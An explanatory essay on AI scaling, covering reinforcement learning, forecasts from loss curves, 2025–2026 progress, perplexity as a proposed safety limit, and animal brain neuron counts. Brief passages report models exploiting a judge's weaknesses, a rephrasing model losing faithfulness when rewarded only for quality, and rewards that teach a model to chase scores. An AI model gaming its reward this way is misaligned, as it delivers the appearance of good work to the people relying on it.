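The team also compared the methods the base model and the trained model used on 240 problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model. The average number of distinct methods per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. On one coding problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 answers.

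Those methods may not have been new to the model. A method that the base model uses in 5 percent of its answers has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that changing how often a model uses its existing methods can raise or lower pass@k without creating any new ones. For example, if the success rate on a problem rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a problem that would probably have gone unsolved in 1,024 attempts will almost certainly be solved.

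Whether training creates an ability or brings out an existing one is partly a matter of degree. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. But an ability that appears once in a trillion attempts exists only in a technical sense, and training that made it reliable would in practice be creating it.

Patel's believer suggested that a model that completes a 500-line programming task once in 100 attempts could train until it succeeds 90 times in 100, and then move on to 1,000-line tasks that were previously out of reach. The crossings in pass@k do not rule this out, because they come from fairly short runs on fixed sets of problems. Frontier models' later progress in mathematics and programming is a more direct test. The published measurements do show that reinforcement learning often narrows a model's range of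 methods, so a developer repeating this process has to keep enough variety for the next round.

### Subjects without a cheap check

All of this depends on finding out quickly and cheaply whether an attempt succeeded, which is much easier in some subjects than in others.

| Subject | Available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Compare the final answer | Accepts right answers from wrong reasoning |
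| Formal proofs | Run a proof checker | Someone must state the theorem in a formal language |
| Programming | Run tests | Tests can miss errors |
| Laboratory science | Do the experiment | Slow and expensive |
| History, strategy or fiction | Ask a person or another model | Judges make mistakes and disagree |

Patel's sceptic argued that original reasoning, unlike a game of Go, has no clear test of success. The believer replied that judging is easier than writing, an argument that does not require a perfect judge. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Then 66 percent of the accepted answers are correct, so training on them could improve the model.

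The improvement depends on the judge making different mistakes from the writer. If both have learned the same false claim, the judge will accept it every time. A model used as a judge also has no independent source of information about the world, so the data-processing inequality applies to its verdicts as it does to the answers. Experiments and human experts can correct shared errors, but they provide far fewer verdicts than a program that runs tests.

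Training also tends to exploit a judge's weaknesses. When Yu and Xiong rewarded their rephrasing model for quality but not for faithfulness, its text became less faithful to the source, with an average similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.68 for the untrained model. When they rewarded both, similarity rose to 0.75.

Training a model on subjects with checkable answers might also improve it in subjects without them, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

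## How past extrapolations have fared

Developers used small models to predict the loss of larger ones, while sceptics predicted that larger models would soon stop getting much better. Both groups made their predictions early enough to check against later models.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast for a commercial model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The team trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve:

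L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss using the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

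Four orders of magnitude is a longer extrapolation than a developer usually needs to plan the next model. But the test conditions were favorable, because the recipe stayed the same and no developer was yet close to using up the public web. It is also only one success, which OpenAI chose to publish. By contrast, Videau and colleagues found errors of 5 percent when forecasting much smaller models.

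OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecasts were close for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the team left out the 15 hardest problems. This kind of forecast can't cover problems that none of the smaller models ever solve.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about scaling. A single large run can disprove the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, and that claim held when tested with GPT-4. The claim that new abilities emerge as error falls can't be disproved this way, because nobody predicts which abilities will appear or when.

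### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". *Is AI progress slowing down?* quoted this remark but called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

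The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* drew a much broader conclusion, forecasting "the saturation of AI intelligence at below domain-expert human level". Part of its evidence was that scores on MMLU, the set of exam-style questions, had barely risen since early 2023. But those scores had little room left to rise. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, while errors in about 6.5 percent of the questions limit the highest legitimate score to about 93 percent.

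Claude 3.5 Opus may have been delayed for another reason. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic had finished the model, and it had improved as expected with scale. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic then used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's output. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could transfer most of the larger model's ability to the cheaper one, it had little reason to sell the larger one. If this account is right, larger pretraining was producing better models, but outsiders could not see this from the list of released models.

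### What GPT-4.5 showed

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Nobody outside the company could compare its loss with that of earlier models until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, then compared them with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"):

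| Model | Main change from GPT-4o | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Larger pretrained model | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | More reinforcement learning and reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |

The loss figures support The Information's report. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only by about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The 0.03 figure may be too low, because OpenAI changed its method of splitting text into tokens after GPT-4.

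Under the Chinchilla formula, each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before, so a smaller improvement does not mean that the curve has failed. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4.5's training compute nor the forecast for the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fell short of that forecast.

GPT-4.5 also scored clearly higher than GPT-4o, by ten points, but reinforcement learning raised the score by 15 to 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss. A developer deciding where to use more compute in early 2025 had good reason to choose reinforcement learning, even if pretraining was still following its scaling curve.

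### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The forecast of a general halt was wrong. Three measures that still had room to rise show large gains:

- **Length of tasks.** METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. Understanding AI gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate is rough, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.
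- **Paid freelance work.** The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.
- **Combined benchmarks.** In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

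The speed-up on the Epoch index began several months before the reports of a slowdown. Models have also surpassed domain experts in some work. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one of the models began to produce groundbreaking results in 2026.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and said that an age of research had followed it, now with very large computers. He still expected pretraining to run out of data and doubted that a 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything, but he did not predict a general halt in progress. Rapid progress through new methods fits this view, so progress alone can't refute it.

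### Where the gains came from

Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Anthropic's figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index despite almost equal pretraining losses.

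These gains came from reinforcement learning and from using more computing to generate a long chain of reasoning before the model answers. The two are hard to separate, because the training teaches the model to use the extra reasoning well. The work had begun long before the slowdown reports. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that the first results that made OpenAI confident about scaling up this training came in mid-2023. Spending has since shifted toward reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that it made up more than half of the data supplier's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI has an interest in promoting such data because it sells it, but the figures are about its own business.

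Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. OpenAI's loss was about 0.9 for GPT-5.2, but a later model reached about 0.76. That drop is nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems automating research. OpenAI has not said how much came from larger runs, better data or better designs. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data could account for a large part, but they used far smaller models.

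Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in the company's models to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). More compute per training run was not the main cause. He said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than a fortieth of the training run that Nesov expected the largest data centre of 2026 to handle.

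METR had reached a similar conclusion after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI systems helping with research. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

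Two critics offer other explanations for the speed-up at Anthropic:

- **More compute for experiments.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The compute here runs experiments, and the labour includes work done by AI. If both quadruple, progress quadruples, but would have little more than doubled if only labour had grown. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers proportionally more computing power, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half.
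- **Reinforcement learning that arrived later.** In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that neither company sped up twice. Both may have had the same cause, large-scale training in reasoning, at different times.

Tadepalli's assumption about compute is a guess at what Anthropic did, and nostalgebraist infers a cause from the timing of two changes. Neither writer treats ever larger runs along the old pretraining curve as the main cause.

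### Does larger pretraining still pay?

Sara Hooker, former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. One piece of evidence is that small recent models such as Llama 3 8B outperform much larger old ones such as BLOOM and Falcon 180B.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. The table uses the token counts developers disclosed, the rule C ≈ 6ND and the published Chinchilla constants.

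| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.95 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.88 |

Llama 3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, and the formula correctly predicts that it is the better model. Falcon is an exception because it used five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B but is the worse model. Meta's data, recipe or later training must have made the difference.

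*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises another of Hooker's points, that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on tasks. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker had already questioned laws that regulate models by their training compute, because of similar doubts. McCandlish's disclosure supports this criticism, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some of the most capable models of 2026.

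Larger pretraining still improves models. The clearest evidence is GPT-4.5, which scored ten points higher than GPT-4o and differed from it mainly in having a larger pretrained model. The recent falls in loss also came with large gains in ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes a rare loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models") describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 that had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. At OpenAI, the breakthroughs in mathematics began with the model whose loss was about 0.76.

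These newer cases are weaker evidence that size itself produced the gains. A better algorithm can lower the loss without a larger training run, and both companies were also improving the later stages of training. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Pachocki's example from mathematics, because many things about the models were improving at once.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose a common measure of progress. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

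perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, which are the same as losses. The table converts them to perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
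| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with breakthroughs in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The change from fluent conversation to research mathematics corresponds to a rise of only ten percentage points in the last column, although reinforcement learning also contributed. Loss also improves slowly as compute increases. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by loss and notes that, under Kaplan's 2020 law, it grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Doubling accuracy would therefore take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the lower loss improves a model's abilities, and Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the unknown minimum.

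Kaplan replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as a limit for three reasons:

1. **Loss leaves out reinforcement learning.** A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.
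2. **Developers could manipulate it.** By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to optimise it.
3. **A limit could make training riskier.** Developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task.

Pachocki had already acknowledged the first problem, that long reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers added that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

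Losses from different companies are also hard to compare because their tokenizers and test data differ. Longer tokens give the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer, and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It suggested that companies report bits per byte in future, since a text's length in bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

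Part of OpenAI's improvement could also reflect a shift towards code in its training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that the company measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code. A developer can lower the loss on code by training on more code, and in Roberts and colleagues' experiment the loss on code fell without any gain on ordinary web text. Pachocki himself warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models were trained on.

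### Did the models follow the original curve?

The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from scale, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss by date and not by compute, parameters or tokens. Both companies' accounts of their research suggest that better training methods played a large part in 2026. If so, the forecasts of steady improvement came true partly because of advances in method, which the original formula leaves out.

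The argument from finite data has not been fully tested either. The table shows how many tokens a run would process if it used 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 Claude models.

| Tokens per parameter | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| 20 (the Chinchilla rule) | 18 trillion |
| 240 (Nesov's estimate for sparse models) | 63 trillion |
| 2,000 (100 times the Chinchilla rule) | 183 trillion |

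Patel and Han write that developers overtrain frontier models by up to the amount in the last row. A run overtrained by that much would still need less than two passes over the 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens in Epoch AI's central estimate, and repeating text once works almost as well as using new text. Many of the best models of 2026 may therefore have improved without running so short of text that their results would depart from the scaling curve.

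Some of the sceptics' narrower predictions are still unresolved. In 2024, the site AI as Normal Technology argued that training on a model's own attempts would work well in self-contained settings such as Go and perhaps programming, but rarely elsewhere. The best-documented gains since then are in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is evidence that the gains extend further, because its projects are ordinary freelance jobs judged by people.

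Pachocki's next forecast has the weakness Rushing and Gomez-Lavin identified. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Reaching that loss will test the power law only if OpenAI also publishes the compute it used and a forecast it made in advance.

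## Whether brain size across species counts against scale

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, and some whales' brains are even heavier. Critics of scaling conclude from this that size does not produce intelligence, and that neural networks will not become intelligent just by getting larger. This objection, unlike the argument from finite text, would apply even if developers had unlimited data.

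A traditional reply is that large bodies need large brains to run them, so only brain size relative to body size matters. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Neurons And Intelligence* that ranking animals by that ratio puts a shrew first. Many biologists instead use the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. In one common version, expected brain mass is proportional to body mass to the power 0.66, so an animal ten times as heavy should have a brain about 4.6 times as heavy.

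*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 7 to 8 for people, about 3 for whales and dolphins, and 1.3 for African elephants. But EQ puts elephants level with camels and squirrels, which does not fit their behaviour, and it ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

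### Counting neurons instead of grams

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed comparing the number of neurons instead. With Roberto Lent, she introduced a fast way to count them in 2005, the isotropic fractionator:

1. Cut the brain into regions and grind each one in detergent, which leaves a liquid full of loose cell nuclei.
2. Mix the liquid evenly, stain the DNA and count the nuclei in a few small samples.
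3. Add an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and measure what share of the nuclei it marks.

If a region produces 100 millilitres of liquid with 10 million nuclei per millilitre, and the antibody marks a quarter of them, the region has 250 million neurons.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues applied the method to one adult male African elephant. Its brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the usual 86 billion in humans. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely associated with higher cognition, had only 5.6 billion. The human cortex has about 16.3 billion in less than half the mass.

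This result fits the idea that cortical neurons determine intelligence, but it isn't strong support, because the idea was narrowed to fit the result. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognitive ability. By that measure, the elephant should be far more intelligent than a person.

We have some independent reason to discount the elephant's extra neurons. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the surplus controls the trunk or processes very low-pitched calls. If we counted only the usual number of cerebellar neurons, the elephant would have about 29 billion relevant neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a person. Testing this explanation would require tracing how the elephant's cerebellum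 connects to the rest of its brain.

The human figures are also less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the figure of 86 billion neurons to a study of four men's brains. A later study of five women's brains, using the same method, gave an average of 67 billion. Allowing for the tiny samples, Goriely puts the plausible average at 73 to 99 billion for the first group and 61 to 73 billion for the second. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, the lowest of which is still nearly twice the elephant's count.

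### The pilot-whale problem

The long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, may have more neurons in its neocortex than people do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that it has 37.2 billion, almost twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that neuron count does not explain why people are cognitively superior to whales.

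The brains came from ten animals killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands. The team estimated the number of neurons using stereology. They counted cells inside small frames placed on thin slices of tissue, converted the counts into a density and multiplied it by the volume of the cortex. They counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, and their estimates for the whole cortex ranged from 29.1 to 46.3 billion.

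Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted a far lower number, only about 3 billion neurons in a pilot whale's cortex (Kazu, Maldonado et al., *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, 2014). Whales descend from hoofed mammals, whose cortical neurons become much sparser as their brains grow, and the group extrapolated from that pattern.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction on another species. An earlier study had used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in minke whales. The 2025 study used the isotropic fractionator and found 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion expected for a non-primate cortex of that mass. Its formula for hoofed mammals and whales gives about 3.5 billion for a brain of the average mass in Mortensen's sample, less than a tenth of Mortensen's estimate.

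Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the earlier study's higher minke estimate to sparse sampling. That study examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame. Such a small sample can misrepresent a cortex where neuron density varies.

This explanation seems incomplete. The random error in a count of 200 cells is about 7 percent, so small samples alone would not produce a fourfold excess. Uneven density would not either, because if all the grey matter in the minke brain had been as dense as its densest piece, which had 4,510 neurons per milligram, the total would have been only 5.1 billion.

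So one of the methods probably has a systematic error, and it could be the newer one. If the antibody failed to mark some whale neurons, the isotropic fractionator would count them as other cells. Goriely notes that some types of neuron lack the protein the antibody attaches to. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that their count of other cells, 133.5 billion, is consistent with the earlier study's. But 9.6 billion unmarked neurons would have raised that count by only 8 percent, so the agreement does not rule out this error.

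The advance prediction is better evidence for the lower number, as are tests in which the fractionator agreed with careful stereology. But the team had only one minke whale, and pilot whales are only distantly related to minkes.

*Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, a 2019 study of dolphins and other toothed whales, sides with the high counts and reports that pilot whales and killer whales have more neurons than people. Its own measurements nevertheless cast doubt on the 37 billion. They come from slices of a few cortical areas:

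| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Common dolphin | 0.8 kg | 20,866 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1.6 kg | 16,909 |
| Killer whale | 6.2 kg | 16,270 |
| Pilot whale, as measured by Mortensen and colleagues | 3.6 kg | 30,900 |

The pilot whale's brain is between the bottlenose dolphin's and the killer whale's in size, but its reported neuron density is almost twice theirs. At a density of 16,500, its cortex would have about 20 billion neurons. Even that may be too high. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that such averages underweight the thick outer layer of whale cortex, which has few neurons.

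The pilot whale could therefore have anywhere from about 3.5 billion to 37 billion cortical neurons. Mortensen and colleagues acknowledge that its cognitive abilities are unknown, and most of the evidence on dolphins comes from captive bottlenose dolphins. A count of 37 billion would show that neurons alone are not enough only if pilot whales are less intelligent than people. That seems very likely, but researchers have not measured how much less intelligent they are.

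### Small brains packed with neurons

Crows and parrots, by contrast, solve hard problems with tiny brains. Crows have abilities comparable to those of some primates, according to the *NSF Workshop Report* (2025), and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to great apes. Neuron counts make this less surprising. *Bird brains* describes a study by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size.

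The table uses neuron counts and brain masses from *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The human row uses the four brains Goriely discusses.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons per milligram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 182,000 |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 96,000 |
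| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150,000 |
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 106,000 |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 57,000 |

Neurons are also arranged differently in birds and mammals, whose lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, with neurons in vertical columns. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists mainly of clusters of neurons, though researchers have found some layers and columns in its sensory regions. If birds and primates evolved similar abilities separately, intelligence does not depend on one particular arrangement of cells.

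### Which measure predicts ability?

No intelligence test works equally well for a crow, an elephant and a whale, so researchers compare species on a few tasks that all of them can attempt. Three well-known studies of brain size reached different conclusions:

- **Primates.** Deaner and colleagues (2007) combined laboratory results from non-human primates. Overall brain size predicted performance better than EQ did.
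- **Self-control.** MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested a wide range of mammals and birds. In one task, an animal had to reach food in a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. Absolute brain size was the best predictor.
- **Problem-solving.** Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave zoo carnivores a locked box with food inside. Species with large brains for their body size opened it more often.

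Success on such tasks also depends on diet, motivation and how well an animal can use its paws or beak. None of the three studies counted neurons. Kabadayi and colleagues later found that ravens did about as well as great apes on the tube task, despite their far smaller brains. According to *Bird brains*, they suggested that the number of neurons, or the size of particular brain regions, might explain this result.

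A survey cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition* supports the first suggestion. It found that birds with more neurons in the pallium show more new behaviours. So do birds with larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies, so the survey does not clearly show which measure matters.

AI Impacts tried to separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain design by comparing two kinds of parrot with two kinds of monkey. One parrot and one monkey had about 1.5 billion neurons, and the other two animals had about 3 billion. Researchers collected reports of the animals' behaviour in the wild and removed most clues to whether the animal described was a bird or a monkey. They recruited 104 people online to judge how complex the behaviour was, and analysed answers from the 77 who had understood the instructions. A separate panel of six, mostly people who work on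 AI, rated a longer version.

Participants rated the macaws and squirrel monkeys, which had more neurons, far above the grey parrots and owl monkeys for tool use, the category they considered most informative. The macaws and squirrel monkeys scored almost the same. In other categories, monkeys scored higher on navigation and choice of shelter, and birds scored slightly higher on social behaviour.

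The tool-use result is weak evidence because it depends on a lack of reports. AI Impacts found no accounts of grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools in the wild, but both are poorly studied and wary of unfamiliar objects, and grey parrots do use tools in captivity. The raters were not animal experts, nobody had checked the method against established tests, and the sample included only four kinds of animal.

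The matching also counted neurons in the whole brain, although the leading hypothesis concerns the cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each neuron in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. The parrots therefore probably had more cortical neurons than the monkeys they were paired with. If cortical neurons were all that mattered, the parrots should have outperformed the monkeys, but overall they did not.

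Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of using neuron counts to infer cognition at all. They wrote *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* to answer critics of an earlier paper in which they disputed Herculano-Houzel's 2023 proposal that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with primates. They note that neuron counts in birds and mammals rise with body mass, so a high count need not mean exceptional intelligence. They also cite experiments in which small-brained fish matched larger-brained animals on several kinds of task.

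Comparisons among people avoid the differences between species. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* notes that people with larger brains have higher IQs on average, but its author knows of no study that has tested whether they also have more neurons. A larger brain does not guarantee more neurons. In Goriely's analysis of data on five women, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, nearly equal to the highest count in the group.

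### Do primate brains scale better?

Herculano-Houzel's scaling rules describe how the mass of a brain region grows with its number of neurons. For the cerebral cortex, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give these relationships, where M is mass and N is the number of neurons:

- Primates: M is proportional to N^1.087
- Other mammals: M is proportional to N^1.576

A thousandfold increase in cortical mass therefore comes with about 575 times as many neurons in primates but only 80 times as many in other mammals. This is because in most mammals neurons get larger and sparser as the cortex gains cells, while in primates they stay densely packed. A primate cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would have about 36 billion neurons, more than ten times as many as the whale.

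Similar rules predict the number of cortical neurons from the mass of the whole brain:

| Species | Predicted cortical neurons | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 1.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Baboon | 3.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 8.2 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 24.5 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe | 1.3 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion |

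Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas argue in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) that the human brain is exceptional among primates only in its total number of neurons. The table is consistent with that view, although the fit for humans is loose, with a third fewer cortical neurons than this rule predicts. An unusually dense cortex therefore does not explain human intelligence.

The believer in Patel's *Will scaling work?* concludes that evolution found a brain architecture that scales unusually well, much as transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, older networks that process text one token at a time. On this view, chimpanzees' mistakes are not evidence of a basic limit of primate brains, because human brains overcame them with about three times the scale and some fine-tuning.

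The analogy leaves out the step from neuron count to performance. Herculano-Houzel's rules predict how many neurons fit into a given mass, whereas a neural scaling law predicts how far error falls as a network grows. Packing more neurons into each gram is closer to putting more transistors on a chip than to inventing a better network, and it does not imply that each neuron contributes more to intelligence.

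Testing the believer's claim would require comparing primates with other animals that have similar numbers of cortical neurons. An elephant has nearly as many as a chimpanzee, and a minke whale has slightly more than a baboon. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place the whale's expected cognitive ability between that of monkeys and great apes, but they infer this from its neuron count, not from tests of its behaviour.

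### Sutskever's plot of brains and bodies

In his December 2024 talk predicting the end of pretraining as we know it, Ilya Sutskever showed a plot of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals lie near one straight line, but hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, follow a steeper one. According to *An observation on self-play*, Sutskever used this to suggest that AI might also have more than one scaling law, and that researchers had so far found only the first.

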